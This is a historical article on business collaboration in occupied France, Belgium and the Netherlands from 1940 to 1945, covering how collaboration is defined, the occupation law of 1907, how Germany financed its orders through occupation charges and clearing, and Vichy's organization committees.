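# Economic collaboration by industrialists and firms under German occupation, 1940–1945

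## The occupied economies and what counted as economic collaboration

Germany overran the Netherlands, Belgium and most of France in May and June 1940 and held them until the liberation of 1944 and 1945. Most firms in the three countries kept working throughout, and many worked for Germany. They built submarine bases and airfields and supplied war material, clothing, food and consumer goods to the German armed forces and German companies. Historians call some of this business economic collaboration, but they disagree about how much.

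According to Lemmes (2008), in *Collaboration in wartime France, 1940–1944*, French industrial output fell during the occupation to its lowest level of the twentieth century, yet on the eve of the Allied landing of June 1944 a third of it served German purposes, and half did in the northern zone. Few French firms acted from political sympathy with Nazism, and few resisted outright. The great majority adapted, on terms that varied considerably between firms.

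### Three defeats, three regimes

Germany began its offensive in the west on 10 May 1940. The Netherlands held out for five days, Belgium for eighteen and France for six weeks. Germany governed each country differently.

Queen Wilhelmina and the Dutch ministers escaped to London. Authority in the Netherlands passed to the commander-in-chief, General Henri Winkelman, while the secretaries-general, the senior civil servants who headed the ministries, handled the daily work of government. The secretaries-general said they were ready to cooperate loyally with the occupier if it pursued no anti-Jewish policy, recognized the international rules on land warfare, and gave no share of power to the NSB, the Dutch Nazi party (Houwink ten Cate 1990, *Generaal Winkelman, secretaris-generaal Hirschfeld en de Duitse bezettingspolitiek in mei-juni 1940*). A German military administration ran the country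 for about two weeks. Hitler then installed a civilian Reich commissioner, the Austrian Nazi Arthur Seyss-Inquart, and the secretaries-general carried on under him.

The Belgian government also went into exile, while King Leopold III stayed behind as a prisoner. Belgium remained under a military administration, led by General Alexander von Falkenhausen in Brussels, until July 1944, when Hitler replaced it with a civilian commissioner a few weeks before the Allies arrived. Falkenhausen also governed the French departments of Nord and Pas-de-Calais, which contained the largest coalfield in France.

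France still had a government on its own soil. The Dutch and Belgian capitulations were purely military acts, but French leaders signed a political armistice. It let Germany occupy three-fifths of the country, including Paris, the Channel and Atlantic coasts and the main economic centres. Marshal Philippe Pétain's government settled at Vichy, in the unoccupied south. In principle it also had authority in the northern zone, subject to the German military commander's approval, and the armistice obliged French officials there to carry out German orders. Vichy went further than the armistice required and sought political and economic collaboration, hoping for a favourable place in a German-run Europe, though Lemmes notes that Hitler never intended to treat France as a partner.

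A French manufacturer who sold to Germany could point to a national government that encouraged the trade and gave it a patriotic justification. In Belgium and the Netherlands the legitimate government was abroad, so any such backing for a firm had to come from civil servants and other businessmen.

The main dates are these:

- **15 May 1940:** Dutch officers sign the terms of capitulation.
- **28 May 1940:** The Belgian army capitulates.
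- **22 June 1940:** France signs the armistice, and in July its parliament votes Pétain full powers.
- **November 1942:** Allied troops land in Morocco and Algeria, and German troops occupy the southern zone of France.
- **June to September 1944:** The Allies land in Normandy and free most of France and Belgium.
- **5 May 1945:** German forces in the Netherlands surrender.

November 1942 was the turning point for firms as well as in the war. Until then, a manager could reasonably plan for a Europe under German leadership. Afterwards, an Allied victory looked increasingly probable, and German contracts that had seemed shrewd in 1941 became a liability. Vichy also lost most of what it had to bargain with. But it had become harder for firms to stop working for Germany. In French construction, German work made up about half of turnover in 1942 and 80 percent in the first half of 1944, so builders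 who wanted to stop had fewer and fewer other clients.

### What a factory owner faced in the summer of 1940

Although Rotterdam and Middelburg suffered heavily, Dutch industry came out of the fighting almost intact because nobody, not even the general staff, had thought of sabotaging the plants. Firms also held large stocks of raw materials, which the country had built up in expectation of a long neutrality, so they could restart at once if they wished.

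The Dutch had strong reasons to want work to resume after the capitulation. Houwink ten Cate counts 325,000 unemployed in a labour force of 2.3 million, about one worker in seven, with 300,000 soldiers about to come home and seek work. The war had cut the sea routes, so it was foreseeable that raw materials would eventually run short and factories would then close. A protocol to the capitulation also required private firms to go on working at full capacity, and a German ordinance threatened punishment for anyone who shut a factory, shop or bank without a valid reason. Strikers faced a military court. On 18 May Winkelman, under German instructions, told industry to stop making arms for the Dutch forces and to continue all other work as normal. Two days later almost everyone was back at work.

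Houwink ten Cate attributes this less to obedience to threats than to employers paying wages by the week, and he suspects that people also wanted the routine of work after a chaotic defeat. The Dutch authorities all recommended calm and dignity, even the prime minister, speaking from London.

French owners faced similar problems on a larger scale. Foreign markets had gone, domestic demand had shrunk, and coal, metals, labour and transport were all scarce. Germany was the only customer left for many products. A German order also brought an allocation of materials that a firm might not get otherwise, because the occupier could control their distribution. Durand (2019), in *Les entreprises françaises face aux occupants (1940–1944)*, describes the alternatives that firms tried: substitute materials, new product lines, different manufacturing methods and the black market. These kept some businesses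 going, but few could avoid deciding whether to supply the occupier.

However Germany financed its orders, German customers paid firms well, and a full order book let owners keep their machines and skilled workers.

### Defining economic collaboration

Every occupation involves cooperation. Bakeries and railways, for example, serve foreign soldiers as well as the local population. A definition of collaboration that included all such activity would cover nearly the whole population and be too broad to separate collaborators from everyone else.

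Lemmes therefore reserves the word "collaboration" for cooperation that is at least partly chosen. The person or firm must have had some room for manoeuvre and some alternative, and gone beyond what living under occupation made necessary. He uses "collaborationism" for cooperation based on ideological agreement with the occupier. Both terms describe how and why someone cooperated, and neither can be inferred from the amount delivered.

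The amount of work a firm did for Germany is a poor guide to how willingly it collaborated. Historians often cite the construction company Sainrapt et Brice as the model of a willing collaborator, although German work made up 40 percent of its turnover between 1940 and 1944, a modest share compared with many other French builders. After the war, the way it had cooperated counted against it. It took on building sites inside Germany, where French firms had no obligation to work. Its head, Louis-Pierre Brice, patented a technical process in Germany and tested his invention with the German navy and the engineering company Siemens.

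French historians commonly sort such behaviour into three types. Collaboration from conviction is the rarest, and Sainrapt et Brice is the usual example, though an imperfect one. Brice had long admired Germany, but he also hoped for lasting business with the continent's dominant economy. His firm also seems to have begun working for the German navy partly under the threat of losing its equipment.

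Collaboration for profit covers firms that willingly took the opportunity the occupation offered. The clearest cases are companies founded during it. In March 1945 France had almost 20 percent more public works firms than in 1939. Some of the new firms owned no machines and had no building experience; they recruited workers and hired them out to the Organisation Todt, the German agency that built the Atlantic Wall, the coastal fortifications against an Allied landing. *Marché Noir*, a history of the French black market, describes a similar case, that of Joseph Joinovici, who made an enormous profit selling scrap metal to the Germans.

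The last type, collaboration for survival, is meant only to keep the firm in existence. When the Germans took over the harbour site at Brest, two subsidiaries of the builder Campenon Bernard had been working there since 1935. Facing requisition, the company carried on. French navy officials approved, because they preferred French builders to German ones and wanted the equipment saved. But Campenon Bernard also became the partner of a German company and worked on the submarine base at Bordeaux, which does not obviously count as collaboration for survival.

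The historian François Marcot has objected to the last of these labels. He reasons that if collaboration implies choice, a firm that did only the minimum needed to survive did not collaborate, and he proposes calling its conduct "forced adaptation". Lemmes accepts that such a firm falls outside his own definition, but he doubts that the new term makes cases easier to classify, because someone still has to decide what the minimum was.

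Profit is weak evidence of an owner's motive, because a private firm that never makes a profit eventually closes. It has to pay wages, replace worn machines and service its debts, so even an owner who wanted only to survive would have looked for profitable orders. Up to a point, his accounts would resemble those of an owner who wanted to get rich. A very large profit, or a firm founded only to earn it, is better evidence.

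The minimum also varied over time and between trades. Construction firms could still find French clients until 1942, especially in the south, so a builder's claim that he had no other work was less credible in 1941 than in 1943, after German pressure had closed most French sites. "Survival" could mean avoiding bankruptcy, keeping the workforce together, or holding on to the equipment that would put the firm in a good position when reconstruction began. An owner could describe any of these as necessity, though the last was close to ordinary competition.

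Dutch historians have had a similar argument in different terms. Houwink ten Cate writes that for some forty years the usual explanation of industry's readiness to work for the Germans was that businessmen think first of their order books. Later historians preferred the term accommodation, meaning an adaptation in which the whole Dutch elite took part, or pointed to unclear law, German drive and the loss of other export markets. For France, by contrast, *Les élites françaises et la collaboration économique* (2020) maintains that business leaders adopted a deliberate strategy as early as the summer and autumn of 1940.

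The definition by choice seems the most useful of these if one applies it to individual decisions rather than whole companies. The same firm could accept one contract under threat, seek out the next and refuse a third. Lemmes concludes that construction firms which had to work for the Germans could often still decide how much work to do, and almost always how to do it.

### What the law of occupation allowed

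The question of what an occupier may demand had an answer on paper. The Hague Regulations, an annex to a convention of 1907 on land warfare, devote a section to occupied territory. They forbid the occupier to confiscate private property, although an army may seize munitions and means of transport from private owners if it returns them and pays compensation at the peace. For firms and workers the central rule is Article 52, whose text appears in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Hague Convention IV* (1907). An occupier may requisition goods and services under these limits:

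- The demand must serve the needs of the army of occupation.
- It must be in proportion to the resources of the country.
- It must not oblige inhabitants to take part in military operations against their own country.
- The occupier must pay in cash where possible, or otherwise give a receipt and pay as soon as it can.

The words "military operations" were hard to interpret. The Judge Advocate General's School's *Law of Belligerent Occupation*, a textbook that the US Army issued to its law students in June 1944, concedes that any service to an occupying army may help its operations indirectly. Lawyers tried to separate direct help from indirect. On most views an occupier could make people bake bread for its troops, slaughter cattle, bring in the harvest and repair roads and bridges of general use, but not dig trenches, build fortifications, repair weapons or produce ammunition. The legal writer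 Ferrand, whom the textbook cites, held that an army could not force factory heads or their workers to make arms.

The authorities disagreed about cases that fell between these examples. Ferrand's ban covered uniforms and harness for enemy troops, whereas a 1944 US Army circular allowed prisoners of war to make cloth and leather that soldiers would wear. The jurist Hersch Lauterpacht observed that states in practice distinguished military operations from preparations, and that under this distinction they could compel people to build fortifications behind the front. Many continental writers thought an occupier could make railwaymen transport ammunition and even its own troops, as long as no battle was near.

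The owner of a cement works would seldom know whether his product was going into a public bridge, which was permissible, a road that led only to a fortified position, which was not, or a coastal bunker, about which the experts differed. Coal, cloth and lorries raised the same problem, because the war drew on whole economies.

The limit to the "needs of the army of occupation" was clearer, and more awkward for Germany. It excluded requisitions for German industry at home or for troops in other countries. Germany had ignored that limit in occupied territory during the First World War, and a Franco-German tribunal later ruled one such requisition, of goods in Antwerp, unlawful. Much of what Germany wanted from western Europe after 1940 therefore could not be lawfully requisitioned.

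A contract avoided the problem, because Article 52 limits what an occupier can compel and does not address firms that sell voluntarily. According to Houwink ten Cate's summary, the German army's instructions for the western campaign, drawn up before the invasion, made the Hague rules the guide to everyday policy in order to win the cooperation of leading industrialists and so fit an intact economy into Germany's own. The law gave a manager grounds to refuse an order to make weapons, but little help when he was offered good money for less obviously military goods while his workers stood idle.

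States closed some of these gaps only after the war. *The Functional Beginning of Belligerent Occupation* explains that the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 set stricter conditions after the Nazi system of forced labour had exposed the weakness of Article 52. An occupier may compel only people over eighteen to work, must pay them fairly and must keep them inside the occupied territory. Unlike the 1907 rules, the convention also forbids an occupier to create unemployment or restrict job opportunities in order to induce people to work for it.

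## How Germany paid for its orders, and whether conquest was profitable

In 1940 Germany's foreign exchange reserves were tiny compared with the raw materials it needed, and it did not want to spend its own money on goods from countries it had just beaten. Refusing to pay would have been worse, because unpaid firms in an industrial economy stop producing. The occupier therefore paid each supplier with money taken from the supplier's own country. Klemann (2016), in *Financial and Monetary Developments in the Occupied Netherlands, 1940–45*, cites a German economic journal that in 1943 called this a refined requisition policy.

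### Occupation costs, the exchange rate and clearing

As the German army advanced across France, its soldiers paid with special notes called Reichskreditkassenscheine. These were legal tender in France but could not be used in Germany, so spending them could not raise German prices. The Banque de France, the central bank, had to redeem them for francs. *The Long Shadow of Vichy*, by the economic historian Eugene White, reports that the bank charged a total of 50 billion francs' worth of the notes to the French government.

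Occupation costs brought in far more. At the armistice talks, the Germans told the French delegation that the charge would be 20 million Reichsmarks a day. At the imposed rate of 20 francs to the mark, that was 400 million francs a day, or 146 billion a year, about a third of France's output in 1939. The money went into a German account at the Banque de France. Officially it was for maintaining the occupying troops, but the Germans could also buy weapons and civilian goods with it. At first they could not spend it all. They cut the charge to 15 million marks a day in May 1941, then raised it to 25 million as the war in the Soviet Union went badly.

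The exchange rate favoured Germany in two ways. White estimates that German money was overvalued against the franc by 50 percent or more, so a mark bought at least 50 percent more in France than it would have at a realistic rate. Because Germany fixed the occupation charge in marks, the overvaluation also increased the number of francs France had to pay. At 13.3 francs to the mark, the original charge would have been about 267 million francs a day instead of 400 million.

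Trade with Germany was settled through a clearing account. Germany had developed this system after 1931, when it in effect left the gold standard and could no longer borrow to cover its trade deficits. Importers in each country paid into a domestic account in their own currency, and exporters in that country were paid from it. If Germany imported more than it exported, its partner's exporters held claims in marks that they could not use. The partner government could make them wait, ration their payments, or have them paid in full in national currency. Scherner and White, in *Paying for Hitler's War*, describe payment in full as the standard practice in France, in Belgium and, until 1941, in the Netherlands.

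By 1944 France had a surplus of 111.4 billion francs on this account. Germany recognized debts of this kind but set no date for paying them. According to Klemann, it recognized them only for non-military goods and charged military supplies to the national treasuries.

### One order for trucks

Suppose that early in 1941 a German army purchasing office orders 100 trucks from a French manufacturer at an illustrative price of 100,000 francs each. The order costs 10 million francs, or 500,000 marks at the official rate. Without the mark's 50 percent overvaluation, it would cost 750,000 marks.

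1. The manufacturer builds the trucks with French materials and labour and delivers them.
2. The purchasing office draws 10 million francs from the German account at the Banque de France. This is one-fortieth of a day's occupation charge, so France supplies the money for the whole order in 36 minutes.
3. The francs reach the manufacturer's bank. He pays his workers and suppliers and keeps the profit, just as he would after selling to the French army.
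4. The Banque de France has created the 10 million francs and enters them in its books as a debt of the French state. There is now more money in France, but the trucks have gone to the Germans.
5. Vichy tries to draw the money back in. If it manages as well as it did on average between 1940 and 1944, taxes cover 3 million francs and bond sales 3.6 million. The other 3.4 million stays in circulation.

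Vichy's finance ministers called the fifth step "closing the circuit". They pressed banks to buy government bonds and gave the public few other places to put its savings, which kept the yield on long-term bonds at around 3 percent even though prices were rising faster. White attributes the ministers' readiness to do this partly to the belief that France would end up inside a German-run Europe. The bonds did not absorb all the surplus money. Because price controls held down official prices, the rest led to shortages, rationing and a black market, while wages fell far behind prices. The daily adult ration fell from 2,500 calories in 1939 to a low of 1,200.

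The savers and banks who bought the bonds also lost, because inflation after the Liberation sharply reduced the real value of the debt, as Occhino, Oosterlinck and White (2008) explain in *How Much Can a Victor Force the Vanquished to Pay?* People who had lent Vichy money in 1941 therefore bore some of the cost of the trucks, since they were repaid years later in francs that bought much less.

If a company in Germany had ordered the trucks, it would have paid 500,000 marks into the clearing account. The manufacturer would still have received the same 10 million francs from the French side, and France would have gained a claim on Germany for 500,000 marks.

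He also had little financial reason to refuse. As a taxpayer and consumer, he shared the cost of the order with some forty million other people. He would have paid his part of the occupation charge even if a competitor had built the trucks, but the sale was all his. Occhino and colleagues open their paper with a bitter French remark that the Germans had always bought everything correctly, but with money they had stolen from the French.

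### The Belgian issuing bank and the Dutch currency border

Belgium paid in the same two ways, through occupation costs and clearing, but the occupier first had to find an institution to handle the payments. The management of the National Bank had left the country during the invasion, so in June 1940 the German military administration had Belgian banks set up a new issuing bank in Brussels, the Banque d'Émission. It never issued its own notes, because the National Bank soon resumed work and supplied them. The new bank paid Belgian exporters in Belgian francs and held the resulting claims on Germany.

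In the Netherlands the Germans went further. On 1 April 1941 they abolished the currency border, the controls on payments between the two countries. Until then German buyers had to pay through clearing, which gave Dutch officials some view of what was leaving the country and at what price. Afterwards buyers could bring marks into the Netherlands and spend them there. De Nederlandsche Bank, the Dutch central bank, had to exchange the marks for guilders at a fixed rate of about 75 cents to the mark. Its president, L.J.A. Trip, resigned over the measure, and the Germans replaced him with Meinoud Rost van Tonningen, a leading member of the NSB.

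Little changed for a Dutch supplier. He was still paid in guilders, while the unpaid German debt now accumulated as marks at the central bank instead of as a clearing balance. The country was worse off because a control on German purchases had gone. Klemann finds that the money supply grew in parallel in Germany and occupied western Europe, which suggests to him that a common monetary mechanism connected them. Germany could use it to export part of its wartime inflation to the people whose goods it was buying.

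### The size of the French bill

White gives these yearly figures for France, from his work with Filippo Occhino and Kim Oosterlinck. GDP is the total value of a country's output in a year, and all sums are in the francs of the time.

| Year | Payments to Germany (billion francs) | GDP (billion francs) | Payments as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 81.6 | 419 | 19.5% |
| 1941 | 144.3 | 392 | 36.8% |
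| 1942 | 156.7 | 424 | 36.9% |
| 1943 | 273.6 | 493 | 55.5% |
| 1944 | 206.3 | 739 | 27.9% |

The figures for 1940 and 1944 understate how heavy the burden was while it lasted, because the occupation covered only about half of 1940 and Germany had lost most of France by September 1944. The 1943 figure must include more than the daily charge, which at 500 million francs a day came to about 183 billion over a year. Clearing presumably accounts for much of the rest.

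The shares may also be somewhat too high, because official GDP leaves out the black market, which may have been as large as 15 to 20 percent of official GDP. Adding 20 percent to output in 1943 would lower that year's share to about 46 percent, which is still very large.

In 1939 francs, the payments totaled 111 percent of France's GDP for that year. White compares this with the 18 to 21 percent of GDP that the victors demanded from France after 1815, the 25 percent that Prussia imposed in 1871, and Germany's reparations after the First World War, for which the best estimate is 83 percent. Germany ultimately avoided paying those reparations.

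These sums omit the goods that German forces seized in the first months. Alan Milward, whose *The New Order and the French Economy* (1970) long dominated the subject, valued those seizures at 154 billion 1938 francs, about a third of it military equipment. Including them raises White's total to 147 percent of prewar GDP.

How much the payments lowered French living standards depended on how France financed them. White calculates that if France could have borrowed the whole amount abroad on good terms, at 4.4 percent interest with its economy growing by 2 percent a year, it would have had to give up 2.6 percent of GDP each year. This figure is roughly the size of the loan multiplied by the gap between the interest rate and the growth rate. But nobody would lend occupied France that money, so it had to find the resources at home immediately, while its economy was shrinking.

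Occhino, Oosterlinck and White estimated the real burden with a growth model, a set of equations for how households and firms respond to taxes, inflation and controls. They compared the occupied economy with one that made no such payments. In an early version of the work, *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (2006), they put the cost of the payments at a 16 percent cut in consumption for twenty years, with the draft of labour to Germany and the controls on wages and prices adding substantially to it. In the abstract of the published article, they describe the cut only as severe and call the estimates a lower bound, so the 16 percent is best taken as an indication of scale. It also measures the loss to France, which need not equal the gain to Germany.

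### What Germany got

Scherner and White report that money from abroad covered between a quarter and a third of Germany's war costs. Jonas Scherner's separate research on deliveries indicates that the countries under German occupation or influence paid for or produced a similar share of munitions and materials. Earlier historians thought the contribution was smaller and began later. Many looked at Germany's official trade balance, which barely changed because German authorities spent much of the money inside the occupied countries. A submarine base built at Bordeaux, for example, did not count as an import.

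Marcel Boldorf and Scherner have shown that Germany spent a considerable share of the French occupation charge on the war on the Eastern Front. If Germany had requisitioned the goods it bought with this money, it would have broken the Hague rule that limits requisitions to the needs of the army of occupation.

France was the largest industrial contributor in the west. According to Lemmes, it produced 40 percent of the war material made on German orders in the occupied territories in 1943. By the eve of the Normandy landings, a third of French industrial output served German purposes. Scherner and White put the share at a third to a half for both France and the Netherlands, compared with about a tenth for Denmark, and attribute the difference to politics. French factories built 4,142 aircraft and 12,456 aircraft engines between 1940 and 1944, according to d’Abzac-Epezy in *Le secrétariat d’État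 à l’aviation de Vichy et la collaboration dans l’industrie*, and aeronautical products made up half of French arms sales to the Reich.

Lemmes puts industrial orders at about 10 billion marks over four years, not all of which firms delivered. At the official rate that is 200 billion francs, less than a quarter of the payments in White's table. The count of orders is incomplete, but much of the money still seems to have been spent on food, the troops themselves, or the black market.

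### Can an occupier exploit an industrial country cheaply?

Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, concludes that a ruthless invader can repress opposition and compel an industrial society to collaborate. He compares the German occupations of both world wars, the French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr in 1923, the Japanese empire and Soviet control of eastern Europe. Many writers on international relations, whose view he disputes, have argued that conquering a modern economy is no longer profitable, because its wealth depends on skilled people who can work badly or not at all, its population is nationalistic, and holding it down takes troops the conqueror could use elsewhere.

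Liberman also claims that development makes a country easier to exploit. People in an industrial economy depend on wages, rations, fuel and transport, which an occupier can cut off. Farmers in a poor region can live off their own plots, but a steelworks without coal closes and its workers go unpaid. This dependence also gives owners and officials strong reasons to cooperate. Liberman conservatively estimates that a conquered country is worth half as much to the conqueror as a committed ally.

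His thesis is narrower than the title of his book suggests. Times Higher Education's *Vassals can be good for you* points out that he claims only that invaders can use a seized industrial economy for their own purposes. He accepts that this can fail, for instance when the conqueror is unwilling to be ruthless or the conquered economy is too undeveloped. His thesis is also separate from the question of whether the whole war was worthwhile for Germany, and few people would now say that it was.

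Falling output is the most serious objection in the French case. The payments' yearly shares of GDP in White's table add up to about 177 percent, but the payments were worth only 111 percent of 1939 GDP. This implies that real output averaged less than two-thirds of its prewar level over the period they covered. Germany was taking a growing share of a shrinking total. Up to 1943 the payments rose faster than prices, but this could not have gone on indefinitely. An occupier can let machines wear out and workers go hungry if it needs only five years of production, but not if it plans to stay for thirty.

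The Germans caused some of the decline themselves. The line between the occupied and unoccupied zones separated factories from their suppliers and customers. *L'économie de la zone non occupée 1940-1942* (Joly 2007) finds that this reduced output, which hurt the German war economy as well as the French. The line also kept German buyers at a distance from part of French industry. In 1943, after German troops had moved in, the south still supplied only 7 percent of the industrial goods that France delivered to Germany, although it produced 28 percent of national output. Relative to its output, the north delivered about five times as much as the south. The zones had different industries, which may explain some of the gap, but the gap also suggests that exploitation took time to organize and did not follow automatically from military control.

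Lemmes notes that energy shortages, air raids, sabotage and broken transport hampered production, and that many German orders came late, as these problems were growing. Only some of this disruption supports the argument that a hostile population makes conquest unprofitable, because the air raids came from Germany's remaining enemies and an occupier at peace would not have faced them.

The cost of the garrison is hard to assess. White says that few German troops were needed to keep control, because Pétain's government kept the population passive. Germany did station large forces in France, but by 1944 their main task was to meet an Allied invasion. Counting them as a cost of exploiting France shrinks the profit considerably, but the occupation looks cheap if they are treated as an expense of fighting Britain and the United States, which Germany would have had to meet somewhere. In either case,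 France was paying for much of their upkeep.

On balance the French figures favour Liberman, at least over four years. Germany obtained a large transfer with little force. Occhino and his co-authors, quoted in the Wilson Quarterly (2008), conclude that the payments were probably the "maximum degree of exploitation that is feasible when a state is left intact". The last condition matters because the French state collected the taxes, sold the bonds and policed the prices. Lemmes adds that force alone would not have produced the goods, since managers had to negotiate the orders and technicians had to carry them out. Germany needed little force partly because French officials and firms cooperated, so the same result cannot be assumed in a country where they refuse.

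### Why a German share is hard to measure

National totals involve a good deal of guesswork, and the figures for single firms are often less reliable. Pouly (2016), in *Mesurer la Collaboration économique franco-allemande*, describes how Vichy was still building its statistical system while trying to use it. Many German buyers went straight to French firms. In March 1941 Jean Bichelonne, a senior official at the ministry of industrial production, said his offices were recording only a tenth of the orders Germany had placed.

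Even a complete list of German orders would understate how much French factories produced for Germany. Some used French material to make parts for other French factories that were filling German contracts, and recorded only domestic sales. For metalworking in the Nord, exports to Germany were barely 50 percent of production in the uncorrected data, while historians who adjust the data estimate 70 to 90 percent. Contracts can also overstate what Germany received. A Franco-German agreement of 1941 provided for 200,000 tonnes of bauxite, the ore of aluminium, but deliveries seem to have been only 28,700 tonnes.

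Firms also had reasons to adjust their figures. During the occupation, a high share of German business could protect a company from inspections and from losing workers to Germany, so managers were inclined to overstate it. After the Liberation, a high share could help convict them. The chemical firm Ugine told a purge commission in 1946 that German business had made up 14.76 percent of its turnover. Yet it had been a protected factory, a status Germany granted only to plants that did at least 70 percent of their work for the Reich. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless, for example, they cover different plants or years.

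Historians have far more records for the SNCF, the French national railway company, than for most firms, but their estimates of the German share of its traffic still differ by a factor of about three. A commission that reported in 1947 put the share at between 25.9 and 38.6 percent of total traffic. The railway historian Georges Ribeill later settled on 31.3 percent of all traffic and 32.8 percent of goods traffic. The economic historian Michel Margairaz concluded that transport on German account varied between two-thirds and nine-tenths. Pouly's estimate is 86 to 93 percent.

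Pouly attributes the difference mainly to the unit of measurement. Railway engineers measure traffic in tonne-kilometres, the weight of a load multiplied by the distance travelled. She prefers to count wagons, because the Germans and the French were competing for them. By her figures, about 239,000 wagons were available in an average week in the summer of 1942. German military and economic transport took up 206,000 of them, or 86 percent, leaving roughly 30,000 for French needs. She gives this remainder as 7 percent of the total, though it is nearer 13 percent of the available wagons.

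The difference in units cannot fully explain the disagreement, because Ribeill's figure for goods traffic also counts loaded wagons, and it comes to a third. Much of the disagreement must therefore come from which journeys each historian treats as German. Military trains clearly count, but in Pouly's breakdown about half of the SNCF's wagons carried freight under the German economic programme, and another quarter were on hire to the Reichsbahn, the German state railway. The German share is very high if all of these are counted, and much lower if the hired wagons or part of the programme freight are left out. It seems safer to say that the Germans had priority in using most of the wagons than to say that nine-tenths of French rail traffic was German.

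In the spring of 1942 the French side told the Germans that the SNCF had 186,300 wagons, while Vichy's own count was 228,728. Pouly thinks the French gave the lower figure deliberately, because the Germans asked for more wagons whenever they knew of more. From 1943, with the outcome of the war in doubt, the SNCF also replaced the word "rental" with "use" in agreements it had already signed with the Reichsbahn, which made paid contracts look more like requisitions.

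## Vichy's organization committees and the placing of German orders

The occupation charge gave German buyers plenty of francs, but French factories also needed coal and metal, which by the autumn of 1940 they could no longer buy freely. British coal, on which France had long relied, had stopped arriving. Vichy rationed what was left through a new central office, which allocated materials, and new organization committees, one for each industry, which dealt with the firms. In principle, German orders had to go through the same system.

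### The two laws of 1940

René Belin, the minister of industrial production and a former trade unionist, created the committees by a law of 16 August 1940. Every firm in an industry had to belong to its committee and pay dues to fund it. The ministry chose each committee's leaders, mostly from the industry itself. In November the government dissolved the national confederations of both employers and trade unions, which left the committees as the main link between industry and the state.

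The organization committees were responsible for collecting statistics, organizing their trades internally and setting production programmes, according to a review for H-France, a network of historians of France. A guide by the Archives nationales, the French national archives, also lists acquiring and distributing raw materials. The committees varied greatly in size. The one for construction covered 161,000 small building businesses and about 3,000 public works companies.

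A second law, of 10 September 1940, set up the materials office, the Office central de répartition des produits industriels (OCRPI), inside the same ministry. It had separate sections for different materials, and its powers overlapped with those of the committees. According to Lacroix-Riz (2004), in *Les comités d'organisation et l'Allemagne*, the jute manufacturer Robert Carmichael was both the office's allocator for textiles and the director general of the textile committee.

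Historians disagree about where the system came from. Brunet's conference paper *The New Industrial Order* summarizes the usual account, in which Belin hurriedly improvised the August law as a bold assertion of French sovereignty. His 2014 thesis on the steel industry, also titled *The new industrial order*, argues instead that Vichy created the committees largely to make economic collaboration easier.

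Lacroix-Riz goes further and credits the Germans with designing the committees. Her best evidence is a speech about the September law, given a year later at a Franco-German congress in Paris. The president of the Paris chamber of commerce said that the law's drafters had relied heavily on German experience, and he thanked Elmar Michel, head of the economic department of the German military administration, for his advice. But he was speaking to German guests and had reason to flatter them. She also quotes a French ministry note of December 1941 that mentions German advice on allocating materials and on rationing. According to the note, the Germans had also repeatedly asked France to bring its industrial organization closer to their own, which they would hardly have done if the committees had been a copy of it. The evidence therefore looks stronger for German influence on the rationing of materials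 than for German design of the committees.

### From the survey to the delivery

A hypothetical pump factory near Paris in 1941 illustrates how the allocation system worked. The owner reports his machines, workers, stocks and usual output in his committee's survey, and the committee uses such answers to estimate its industry's needs. OCRPI's steel section divides the available metal among industries, and each committee divides its share among its members. The owner's steel quota is perhaps a fraction of what he used before the war, and he needs a separate allocation of coal. Firms found the procedure hard enough that OCRPI published a handbook, *Comment obtenir votre matière première* ("How to obtain your raw material", 1942), whose third edition ran to 292 pages.

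A German navy buyer then offers the owner a contract for pumps. Vichy's policy requires the state's agreement, so the owner sends the contract to his committee or the ministry. Once either approves, the contract gives him access to steel that he could not get for French customers. He builds the pumps, and the navy takes delivery and pays him out of the occupation charge.

A manufacturer could also refuse a German buyer. The allocation rules did not oblige him to accept, and he would formally keep his quota. But French customers had to share whatever steel was left after German orders, so his next quota might be smaller, a risk that a competitor with a German contract did not face.

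According to *Production*, a City of Paris page on the wartime economy, sectors in Paris that the Germans considered strategic had priority for raw materials and sometimes worked more than sixty hours a week. Other businesses lost their supplies or had to close because they did not fit the occupier's needs. Even heavy industry could be short of work, and the average working week in steel fell below 29 hours in July 1941. This helps to explain why, according to Brunet, the managers of the steel committee were willing to oversee production for Germany as long as French steel firms gained from it.

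### Where German officials could intervene

Germany had few people to supervise all this. Radtke-Delacor, in *Die »gelenkte Wirtschaft« in Frankreich*, counts about 1,500 officials in the military administration at first, for an occupied zone of more than 20 million inhabitants. A third of them worked at the Paris headquarters, the Hotel Majestic. By the summer of 1944 only 1,180 officials remained, although they now covered nearly the whole country. The Germans called this a "supervisory administration", in which French offices did the work and German specialists oversaw them. About a fifth of the staff came from German business organizations, such as the Reich's industry groups, so many of them knew the trades they were supervising.

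The Germans began by vetting appointments to the committees. Lacroix-Riz has found a letter of November 1940 in which the French ministry sent Michel's department a list of committee heads. The Germans had already approved the leaders for cars, foundries, steel tubes, office machinery and several other branches. They seldom rejected anyone. In May 1941 they forced out de Muizon, one of the leaders of the wood and furniture committee, for neglecting German interests, but he later kept his post. Lacroix-Riz takes the approvals as a sign that the Germans controlled the committees. They are weaker evidence than she suggests, because a ministry that expected a German veto would have proposed acceptable names from the start, and a man the Germans accepted might still bargain hard in office.

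Control over materials was more extensive, since it applied to every allocation. A German official with a right of veto sat in each section of OCRPI. The main French coalfield was under the German command in Brussels, so the French ministry had little control over the coal its plans depended on. Steelworks needed coal and engineering firms needed steel, so an official who could stop either supply could decide which factories ran without sending them any orders.

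Pierre Nicolle, a business lobbyist at Vichy, noted in his diary in September 1940 that Carmichael, a French official, meant to demand the transfer of raw cotton from the unoccupied zone to the occupied one. The plan would have left the southern spinning mills only 5 percent of their existing stocks, even though the Germans still had no troops there. The entry does not establish that any cotton was moved.

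German authority was also divided. The armed forces had their own armaments organization, independent of Michel's department, and a separate German delegation at Wiesbaden negotiated over the economy of the unoccupied zone. Ministries in Berlin intervened as well. A French firm could therefore deal with a German office that neither Michel nor Vichy fully controlled.

### What Vichy hoped to gain from the orders

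Vichy encouraged firms to accept German orders but wanted each deal to require its approval. Lemmes explains that a government able to grant or withhold French production could ask for something in return. French officials called this policy of seeking concessions for industrial deliveries the *politique des contreparties*. The committees suited the policy well because they told the ministry what each industry could make and gave it a channel for approving the work.

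The government had other aims for these orders. In the short term, it hoped they would protect machines and skilled workers from requisition, keep factories open and limit German purchases of French companies. In the longer term, it wanted to reorganize French industry and learn from German technology.

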